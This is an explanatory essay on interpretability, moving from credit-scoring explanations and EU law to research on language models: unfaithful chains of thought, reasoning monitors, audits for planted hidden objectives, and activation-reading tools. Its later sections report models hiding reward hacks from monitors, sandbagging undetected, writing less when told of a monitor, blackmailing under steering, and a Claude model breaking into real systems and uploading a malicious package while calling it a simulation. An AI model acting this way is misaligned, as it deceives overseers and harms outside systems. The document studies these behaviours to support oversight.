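Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks lenders and courts should not use opaque models with explanations attached. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that post hoc explanations must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that matched the model on every input would make the model unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time, for example, is wrong for one applicant in ten, and nobody knows in advance which applicants those will be.

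The first half of this argument is strong, because a lender with a short, exact account of its model has little reason to keep the opaque version. The second half needs a qualification. An explanation that is wrong for some applicants may still be right for the one who receives it. The narrow LIME explanation is exact for anyone who earns between €1,500 and €2,500, and misleads only when someone applies it outside that range. The applicant needs a stated range and some evidence that the explanation holds there, and standard attributions provide neither.

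Rudin also has practical objections. Adding a separate explanation to an opaque model creates a second system that can fail. A person checking a score can notice a wrong data entry if the formula is readable, but may miss it if the formula is secret and has many inputs. And companies profit from selling opaque scores, while the people who are scored wrongly suffer the consequences.

Rudin argues that using readable models usually sacrifices little accuracy, at least for data in tables whose columns already mean something. Many different models often predict about equally well, and she argues that when the set of good models is large, it probably contains a readable one. One of her examples is a model that uses three rules about age, sex and past offences to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The model was about as accurate on data from a Florida county as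 COMPAS, a proprietary score that can draw on more than 100 factors.

In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO and several partners ran a contest in which entrants had to build an opaque model of home-loan risk and explain it. Rudin's team instead entered a readable model, which sorted the inputs into groups, scored each group separately and combined the scores. Rudin and Radin report in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019) that the readable model was about as accurate as the best opaque models.

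Broader comparisons mostly support her, though not for every kind of readable model. *Benchmarking state-of-the-art classification algorithms for credit scoring* (Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues, 2015) compared 41 methods on eight credit datasets. Several opaque methods predicted defaults better than logistic regression, the simple weighted sum that many lenders use. More flexible readable models seem to close most of that gap. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) tested additive models, which draw a separate curve for each input and add up the results, on 20 datasets. It found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability.

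This fits Suzuki and Wang's theorem, which allows short explanations when outcomes are largely unpredictable. Whether someone repays a loan depends partly on illnesses and layoffs that no lender can foresee, so even the best possible model may not need to be very complicated. Small differences in accuracy can still matter commercially. If a lender decides on a million applications, losing half a percentage point of accuracy means 5,000 more mistakes, some of which would be refusals of people who would have repaid.

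Readable models are harder to find for images, sound and free text. People can understand a rule about income because income means something by itself, but a single pixel doesn't. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples. People can look at the examples, but the measure of similarity still comes from a neural network they can't read. A lender that fed the raw text of bank statements into its model would have the same difficulty. A small business that buys scores from an agency would also struggle to get a readable model, because it can't replace the agency's.

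### Replies from Molnar and Fleisher

The statistician Christoph Molnar, who writes textbooks on interpretable machine learning, objects to what he calls "explainability perfectionism". In *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, he argues that practitioners should use imperfect methods as long as they do more good than harm. Many papers show that a method misleads in some scenario, but almost any useful tool, such as a toaster, can sometimes cause harm.

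Molnar also argues that the methods are less arbitrary than critics suggest. For a linear model, the SHAP value of an input is its coefficient times the difference between its value and the average. If each €1,000 of income adds 10 points and the average income is €4,000, then an income of €2,000 has a SHAP value of 10 × (2 − 4) = −20 points, which is what most people would expect. SHAP values also trace the correct curves for additive models. In his experience, different methods usually give a coherent picture of a model, and even correlated inputs often cause less trouble than theory suggests.

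These examples support the mathematics behind SHAP, but they use linear and additive models, which people can already read. Lenders want SHAP for models in which inputs interact, and Molnar accepts that the values are harder to interpret there. He also says it would hardly be feasible to measure whether explanation methods do more good than harm overall. His test therefore has no general answer, though it may be possible to answer it for a particular use. A developer who sees that an account number has a large SHAP value can investigate, and loses an hour if it was a false alarm. An applicant who hears that a missed payment counted in their favour can't run the model to check, and may make the wrong plans for a year.

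The philosopher Will Fleisher gives a more principled defence in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022). He responds to the charge that post hoc explanations are mere rationalisations because they come from a second model that works quite differently from the first. Fleisher replies that scientists routinely use models that differ from the things they explain. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that do not attract one another. Both assumptions are false, yet the law helps people understand why heating a sealed container raises the pressure inside. In his view, a simple model of an opaque one can give real understanding in the same way, by leaving out details that would hide the main pattern.

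The gas law analogy shows that a false explanation isn't necessarily worthless. But the analogy also depends on physicists knowing roughly when the law works. It is very accurate for air at room temperature and fails at very high pressure, where the size of the molecules and the forces between them start to matter. Physicists also know what the law leaves out, why that is usually unimportant, and how to measure the error.

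The LIME explanation of the refusal can meet this standard for some purposes. It falsely leaves out the change in the rule at €3,000, but it is still a good idealisation for someone who wants to know what an extra €200 a month would do, because the change doesn't affect that answer. It is a bad idealisation for someone who wants to know what income would lead to approval, since that person needs to know about the change. The SHAP value of +2.5 for the missed payment is harder to defend. It leaves nothing out of the model's arithmetic, but it can easily lead people to a false conclusion about what the applicant should have done differently, without any sign that the conclusion is false.

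In *SIDEs* (2024), Emily Sullivan proposes a framework for separating successful idealisations from deceptive explanations. She agrees with Fleisher that falsehood is not in itself the problem, but finds that the leading attribution methods often fail as idealisations, because users lack the evidence and background knowledge that scientists have about their own idealisations.

### What European law requires

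The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it supplied even suggested that her credit was good.

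An expert for the Vienna court thought that the company should disclose much more, including the formula, the value it had assigned to the customer for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check the calculation. The Court of Justice of the European Union instead ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A company must give this explanation even if its model is complex, and disclosing a complex formula or describing every step in detail is not enough by itself.

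The Court wants explanations to be faithful and legible but does not insist that they be complete. It reasoned that people can't properly exercise their right to contest automated decisions without understanding the reasons for them. It suggested that telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough.

The direct approach that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend gives this kind of information. The lender in the example could write that it would have approved the loan with an income of €3,000 or without the missed payment. Both statements are true, short and easy to test by running the model. The SHAP values from the mixed baseline would be a poor basis for contesting the decision, although the Court did not rule on particular methods.

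Statements about what would have changed the result also have limits, because the lender can choose which ones to give and applicants can't run the model to check them. If the model also penalised certain postcodes, the lender could truthfully mention only income, and the applicant would miss the best reason to complain. The Court's requirement that applicants be able to understand which of their data the company used should prevent some such omissions. If a company claims that the details are trade secrets, it must give them to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). National law cannot rule out access to such information as a general matter.

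The EU's AI Act adds a second right. Under Article 86, people can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, if a decision that uses their output has legal or similarly serious effects and the person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The list includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, as the trade association Leaseurope notes. The decision need not be fully automated, so the right could help applicants when a loan officer makes the final choice after seeing a score. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

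It is not entirely clear when this right starts to apply to credit scoring. Article 86 falls under the Act's general date of application, 2 August 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the same date. But in July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for the listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the postponed rules include those on which systems count as high-risk. Article 86 depends on that classification, so although the right formally applies, companies can argue that it has no practical effect on credit scoring until December 2027.

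Even then, it may not apply to every lender. Under the amended Act, systems already in use before that date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. Applicants rejected on the basis of an existing private scoring model will probably have to rely on the GDPR. EU lawmakers are negotiating amendments to that law too, and the consultancy usd expects an agreement in the first half of 2027.

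## Written reasoning: a language model's own account of its answer

A rejected loan applicant needs a separate method to explain the lender's model, but anyone can ask a language model how it reached an answer. The reply is tempting to trust because it is easy to read and comes from the model itself.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic compared one such reply with the model's internal workings. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens.

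Its activations pointed to a different method, with two paths running at once. One path estimates the sum by treating the problem as something near 36 plus something near 60, and arrives at roughly 92. The other path uses only the last digits, and a feature that works like an entry in an addition table turns a 6 and a 9 into a sum ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95.

The model's explanation was partly right, since the model did use the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5, but neither path carries a 1. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while its circuit for adding developed because it produced right answers.

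Explanations after the fact can also be correct. In another test, the researchers described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and asked Claude which other symptom to check for. Claude suggested visual disturbances and explained that the case looked like preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The question hadn't mentioned preeclampsia, but features for it were active before Claude answered. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude suggested asking about appetite instead, which would fit a gallbladder problem. Claude's explanations in both tests sounded reasonable, and only the internal evidence showed which one was correct.

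### Building an attribution graph

That evidence came from attribution graphs, which show the features behind a particular output and how those features affect each other. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes how to trace these effects in a more readable copy of the model.

The researchers first trained a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the model's layers of neurons. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. For each prompt, they built a copy of the model that replaced the neurons with these features and kept the real model's attention patterns for that prompt. Because the features imitate the neurons imperfectly, the researchers also added "error nodes" to supply what was missing. Nobody can interpret an error node, but it shows where the explanation is incomplete.

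They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, removed those that contributed little, and grouped the rest by hand. In the resulting graph for a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin".

A graph of the copy is only a hypothesis about the real model, so the researchers tested it by changing features in the real model. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, Claude answered "Sacramento". They tested the addition feature on a journal citation. Volume 36 of *Polymer* was published in 1995 (36 + 1959), and the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active when Claude predicted that year. When they swapped in the feature for adding a 9 and a 9, Claude predicted 1998.

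These tests support the steps in the graphs but can't show that the graphs include every important step. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those successes. Even in these examples, they think they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method also can't explain why the model attends to one word rather than another, and in an example about French antonyms, a crucial step seemed to happen in the attention. The two-path account of addition is therefore a partial explanation, though it is better tested than Claude's own explanation.

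### Reasoning that comes before the answer

Claude explained its sum after giving the answer, so the explanation can't have affected the answer. A chain of thought can affect the answer, because the model writes it before answering and then reads it. A language model produces one token per pass through its layers, and within a pass, results move only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from the last layer can reach the first layer only as a written token, which becomes part of the input for the next pass. If a calculation needs more successive steps than one pass allows, the model has to write some of them down.

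A language model can add 36 and 59 in one pass through its network. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers that way is much harder, but the model can write out the partial products and add them up later. The text then serves as working memory and is part of the computation.

Written reasoning still doesn't record everything, because the model also does work in each pass that never appears in the text. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it had written any of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues showed that these features strongly influenced the final word. They found such planning in about half of the poems they examined.

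Researchers can test whether a model relies on its written steps by altering them. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes experiments by Lanham and colleagues, who cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes and found that models could still reach the right answer. Those models may not have needed the text, or they may have corrected the mistakes without writing the corrections down. If an alteration changes the answer, the text affected the answer, but factors missing from the text may have affected it too.

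### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers can test whether a chain of thought omits something that influenced the answer. They ask a multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and a complete account of the reasoning would mention the hint.

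Researchers at Anthropic ran this experiment in 2025 with six kinds of hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Both are reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. In most of these cases, someone reading the chain of thought would have missed what changed the answer.

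How often a model acknowledges a hint depends heavily on the type of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. This may be because a harmful hint conflicts with the model's own working and has to be discussed, while a helpful hint creates no conflict. A developer who tested only harmful hints would have greatly overestimated how often this model acknowledges hints. The same paper cites a study in which reasoning models mentioned hints much more often than non-reasoning models, but that study used only one type of hint.

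Models can also give misleading reasons when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions between answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might be asked whether one river is longer than another, then asked the reverse, and say yes both times with a plausible argument for each answer. The rate of such contradictions was 7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering.

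Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore almost never contradicted itself in this way, although it did not mention most of the planted hints it used. Both results can hold because an influence the model doesn't mention can still affect its answers consistently. For example, a model that always judged the more famous river to be longer would answer both questions consistently, even if its reasoning never mentioned fame.

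### A penalty on the reasoning

Even incomplete reasoning can expose misconduct. Models in training sometimes reward hack, meaning they get a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers proposed checking models' chains of thought for reward hacking. They had found an advanced model doing it on a task that involved fixing a small code repository.

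When a model's written reasoning reveals a hack, developers may want to penalise the model for what it wrote. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run where this happened by accident, because a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model, including Gemini 4 Argon. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

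During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's written reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the run by the written reasoning would have thought that hacking had declined sharply, when it had probably increased.

Suppose the model hacked 200 of 1,000 tasks at the start and 252 at the end, a 26% increase. Hacks its reasoning didn't mention would have risen from 22 to 92, or from about 1 in 37 to 1 in 9 of all solutions whose reasoning mentioned no hack. Hacks it did mention would have fallen only from 178 to 160, so much of the 61% drop presumably came from the model using fewer or milder words for hacks it still mentioned.

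In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning from the grading process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the 26% rise in hacking, since models may learn to hack more during training even without such a penalty.

A simple example shows why the penalty can backfire. Suppose a correct-looking solution scores 1 point, honest work succeeds 40% of the time, and a hack always succeeds. If the penalty deducts 0.8 points for mentioning a hack, then honest work scores 0.4 points on average, an open hack scores 0.2, and a silent hack scores 1. Honest work now scores higher than an open hack, but a silent hack still scores highest. A larger penalty wouldn't change this, because it never applies to silent hacks.

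The same problem can affect any explanation that developers train a model to improve. Unless the training checks the explanation against what the model did, the model can raise its score by changing only the explanation. Google cites this run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

### When a model has to write its steps down

The hint experiments show that a chain of thought can omit an influence on an answer, but someone watching for sabotage only needs the reasoning to contain enough evidence of it. Researchers call this property monitorability, the extent to which a monitor (often a second language model) can infer something about a model's behaviour from its reasoning. For example, reasoning that leaves out a minor hint might still reveal a plan to disable a security system.

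The best argument for monitoring is that some tasks are too hard to do without writing. A hint can change an answer within a single pass, but a model that needs thousands of tokens to work out a plan has to write down the intermediate steps. To hide them from a monitor that reads everything, it would have to disguise them as text about something else, which is called steganography.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, describes a test of this. The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra software tasks and told it to secretly solve a mathematics problem at the same time, hiding the numerical answer in its code. They chose problems that took the model between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra could solve them, but a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions always detected the secret work. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, almost completely failed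 some problems that it could usually solve openly.

This supports the argument, but the monitor had an advantage because it knew to look for irrelevant mathematics. Real monitors often don't know what kind of misconduct to expect, and a sabotage plan may look more like ordinary engineering than a stray mathematics problem does. In another test, Astra was secretly instructed to escape from a sandbox, an environment meant to limit what it could access. When it reasoned more, it was more likely to reveal what it was doing, so a monitor that read only its reasoning caught it more often.

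### Newer models write less

The argument applies only to tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning, and newer models can do more without it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured how hard a competition mathematics problem Astra could solve in a single pass, expressing difficulty as a length of time. Astra had a 50% success rate at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that Astra's figure may be too high if some of the problems were in its training data. Anthropic found the same trend in Claude Mythos 5.2, which was one reason its interpretability team changed priorities.

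Astra also tends to write less when it is free to reason. In OpenAI's standard tests, a monitor that saw only the chain of thought found less evidence of misbehaviour in Astra's reasoning than in Sol's. This was mostly because Astra's chains of thought were shorter, and some were empty or nearly empty. The difference mostly disappeared when OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length.

Some omissions remained even in long reasoning. In one health test, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave what looked like independent grounds for them. Astra's final answers cited the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, so the answer could be more informative than the reasoning behind it. On programming tasks that were impossible to do honestly, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol was more open about getting around the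 rules.

Astra can also follow instructions about how to write its reasoning. OpenAI measured this by adding instructions to test questions, such as to avoid certain words or use only lowercase letters in the chain of thought. The table shows how often each model complied when its reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long.

| Model | Reasoning that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
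| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

When answering one history question, Astra was told to think about anything else. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right answer. A monitor would have learned nothing from this reasoning, but it isn't steganography, because Astra evidently didn't need the text to find the answer.

OpenAI doesn't know why this ability increased. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought, so an accident like Google's is an unlikely explanation. The ability grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful outputs, along with the ability to solve problems without writing. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored even higher than Astra on the same kind of test, and that nobody knew this when Gemini came out because the test didn't exist yet.

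Astra sometimes used this control without being instructed to. OpenAI told it to attack a decoy server, and a monitor that read only the reasoning detected every successful attack. When the researchers mentioned such a monitor, Astra wrote much less reasoning and the monitor missed some attacks. A few successful attacks had no written reasoning. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every successful attack, because attacking a server leaves obvious traces.

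Actions are less revealing when a model deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging, because a wrong answer looks the same whether the model didn't know the right one or chose to avoid it. OpenAI told Astra and Sol to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and both models' accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told them to avoid detection, a monitor that checked the reasoning for sandbagging caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring, which also had access to the answers, caught almost none from either model.

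Most of these failures occurred when OpenAI had told the model to misbehave or evade monitoring. OpenAI released Astra partly because it broke security and safety rules less often than Sol in other tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, for example, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct. But if those flags depend on what a model writes in its reasoning, a model that reveals less will receive fewer of them even if it behaves no better. OpenAI says it will not accept further losses of monitorability beyond a certain limit without new evidence that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations. It is investigating alternatives such as monitoring activations, which safety auditors already read to look for a model's undisclosed aims.

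## Safety audits: finding hidden aims with incomplete tools

Before a developer releases a model, safety auditors try to find out whether it has aims that don't show in its answers or written reasoning. Some of their tools read the model's activations. No one knows for certain whether a real model has a hidden aim, so researchers test these tools on models in which they have planted one.

### Four teams and a planted objective

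Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a test in March 2025. They gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the hidden objective of pleasing reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later studied the same model, it first trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and hide the reason.

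Four teams then had three days to find the objective. The three that had the model's weights and training data succeeded. These teams used a mixture of SAEs, searches of the training data and tests of the model's behaviour. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model, and it failed.

None of these successes depended on interpretability alone. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that interpretability tools helped auditors trace the odd behaviour to the training data behind it. The losing team lacked both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show how a team with only the weights would have done.

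A later experiment used AI agents as auditors. Agents with an SAE succeeded when the SAE had been trained on the invented documents and failed when it had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that such an SAE may be little more than a complicated search engine for incriminating documents. It would be less useful for finding a real hidden aim, which might not come from any particular document.

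### Suppressing the recognition of a test

Auditors of real models also have to consider that a model may behave well because it recognises the test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes 100 "honeypot" scenarios, which give the model a chance to benefit from unethical behaviour, such as deleting evidence against itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never took the chance, but in more than 80% of its responses it wrote that the scenario looked like a test.

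The researchers used steering to test whether this recognition affected the model's behaviour. They tried four directions made from pairs of prompts, as well as ten SAE features, including ones for fictional content and for living in a simulation. For one of the four directions, they recorded the model's activations on a prompt describing the assistant as an AI being tested in a simulated conversation, and on another describing it as an AI talking with a user. They subtracted the second set of activations from the first to get a direction that should represent being tested, then pushed the model's activations the opposite way at every token.

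In the honeypot scenarios, every direction made the model mention testing less often. Some also made it take more misaligned actions, meaning the unethical ones the scenarios were designed to elicit. The table shows the results for three sets of tests.

| Test | Responses that mentioned testing, without steering | Misaligned actions without steering | Misaligned actions with the most effective steering |
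|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | A few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In one honeypot, the steered model did its routine work and then deleted the incriminating files. Without steering, it refused to delete them and didn't mention a test. This suggests that recognizing a test can affect a model's response even when the model doesn't write about it.

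Steering can show that a direction influences behaviour, which reading activations can't do. The researchers also steered with ten random SAE features at the same strength and saw no misaligned actions, so the increase probably didn't come just from disturbing the model.

It is harder to show what the direction represents. It could mix recognition of tests with something like ethical caution, and removing both would look the same as removing only the recognition. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because the prompts didn't mention good or bad behaviour, but can't rule it out. The steered model also deleted the files without reasoning about it first, which is unusual for this model and could mean that steering impaired its judgement.

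The 8–9% is the highest result from 14 directions, and the researchers had adjusted the strength of the steering to produce visible effects, so it is not the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave if it took the scenarios for real. With 100 prompts, a measured rate of 8% is also consistent with a true rate from about 4% to 15%. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage tests without any steering. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed below those rates even under the most effective steering, so recognising tests explains only part of its better behaviour.

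In mid-2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention that it was being tested, though this had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

### Natural language autoencoders: activations in words

Researchers have to suspect that a concept matters before they can steer a model away from it. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in ordinary sentences, so an auditor can start without a particular concept in mind. The auditor picks one token in a transcript and copies the model's activations at one layer, often about two thirds of the way through the network. A second copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives these activations in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short passages describing them. A third copy, the reconstructor, predicts the activations from the passages alone.

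Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score the result by the share of variance explained, as for SAEs. The finished NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8, leaving 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained. Because training rewards only accurate reconstruction, some verbalizers in early experiments produced garbled text that the reconstructor could still use. The researchers prevented this by first training both copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5, given the text, guessed what a language model would be thinking at that point. The verbalizer therefore starts by imitating another model's guesses, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

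They checked the descriptions in several ways:

- They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts or translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the two copies were probably not using a private code.
- They deleted individual statements. Removing true ones harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to test any single statement.
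- They edited a description and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a steering direction. When Claude was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse. Claude then switched to "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

NLAs often invent details. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle the passage didn't mention. Statements about the general theme were right more often than specific ones, and statements that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable. Longer training did not reduce the rate of false statements. An auditor can check statements about the text by reading it, but has no such check for statements about the model's internal reasoning.

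For this reason, Anthropic uses NLAs mainly to generate hypotheses. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had classified the user as a native Russian speaker. Researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not. Those examples confirmed their suspicion, even if the descriptions were wrong about other things.

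NLAs also pick up signs that a model recognises a test without mentioning it. The researchers read descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript if any referred to a test. Anthropic reports such signs in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, and under 1% of ordinary conversations. The rates moved in the expected direction when the researchers made test questions more realistic or steered the model towards or away from recognising tests. But the rates are useful only for comparisons, because reading more tokens would raise them. In a test of whether Claude would blackmail an engineer, the NLA descriptions showed fewer signs of recognition than Claude's own written reasoning did.

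The researchers then had AI agents investigate the model with the planted objective. An agent with an NLA, but no access to the training data, found the objective in 12% to 15% of its attempts. Without an NLA, agents succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The NLA was not trained on the invented documents, but it started as a copy of the model that was trained on them.

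This is better evidence for interpretability than the original contest, but the agent still failed in at least 85% of its attempts. If attempts were independent, 20 of them would include at least one success more than 90% of the time, but the auditor would then have to work out which two or three of about 20 reports were right. The choice of layer also mattered, since an NLA for a later layer described some of the model's individual biases but never mentioned reward models. When agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, they often found the fictional study almost immediately and gained nothing from the NLA.

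### The Jacobian lens: words a model is ready to use

An NLA generates hundreds of tokens for each activation it describes, so using it on a whole long transcript takes too much compute. The Jacobian lens needs less. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced the lens as a way to list the words that an activation makes a model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. *Circuits Updates* and other Anthropic work have since built on it.

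Researchers first measure how a tiny change in each activation at one layer affects the activations in the final layer, at the same token and all later ones. A table of such effects is called a Jacobian. They average these tables over many tokens in 1,000 texts to get one table J for the layer. The averaging matters because an activation can have an unusual effect in a single text, and the lens should show what it usually does. To read a particular activation h, they calculate

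scores = W × norm(J × h)

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step and W is the table it uses to turn final activations into a score for each token. The highest-scoring tokens are the reading.

For example, suppose a layer has only two activations. On average, raising the first by 1 raises the score of "fake" by 2 and the score of "code" by 0.5, while raising the second by 1 lowers the score of "fake" by 1 and raises the score of "code" by 1. If we ignore the rescaling, activations of 3 and 1 give "fake" a score of 2 × 3 − 1 = 5 and "code" a score of 0.5 × 3 + 1 = 2.5. The lens would list "fake" first, even if the model's next word was neither.

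The researchers tested whether the model uses what the lens shows. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the lens before Claude answered. When they replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, Claude named rugby. Across 14 categories, such replacements put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

They also applied the lens to the model with the planted objective. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 at the start of its answers, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a comparable model without the objective. But the researchers already knew which words to look for. An auditor who didn't might have passed over them in a list that also included "chat", "assistant" and "bot".

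Researchers also used the lens to check again how Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaves when it recognises a test. In blackmail scenarios, they removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". The share of responses that mentioned a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180 runs (7%). In most of the other runs, Claude still refused to blackmail and gave ethical reasons. These results agree with the earlier steering results, although the 180 runs used only six prompts.

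The lens can only show concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two words. It doesn't show how concepts relate to each other. Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model, and some later ones also make no sense. The patterns it detects account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. The researchers found that models could do routine processing without these patterns, and they warn that a well-practised form of misbehaviour might bypass them too.

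Outside tests have been less favourable. *J-Lens* compared the method on two models with the older logit lens, which applies W directly to the middle layers. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. These models are tiny by current standards, and the original study didn't establish whether smaller models have the same structure. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* advises users to expect false positives. In October 2026, Anthropic published an improved version, the J++ lens, after finding that some tokens added a lot of noise to the average. The new version groups similar activations, calculates a Jacobian for each group, and gives little weight to groups that produce poor readings.

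### Investigating a real incident

In 2026, Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a setup error had given it to them. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. Claude then used login details from one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

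Claude repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything was a simulation. Anthropic accepted this as the explanation in its first report, but later decided that it had relied too much on what the model wrote, and examined the model's activations as well. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* lists NLAs among the methods. The results "weakly suggested" that Claude's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it.

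Experiments on Claude's behaviour gave stronger evidence. The investigators restarted Claude from points in the transcript and changed what it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, Claude was more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it usually carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same computer output without the earlier transcript, were much more likely to judge that it came from a real system. Anthropic concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards deciding that the systems were simulated, so that it could finish the task.

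Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real. A better tool for reading activations would not have made up for this omission, because auditors can only use it on the situations they think to run.

### What an alarm and a silence are worth

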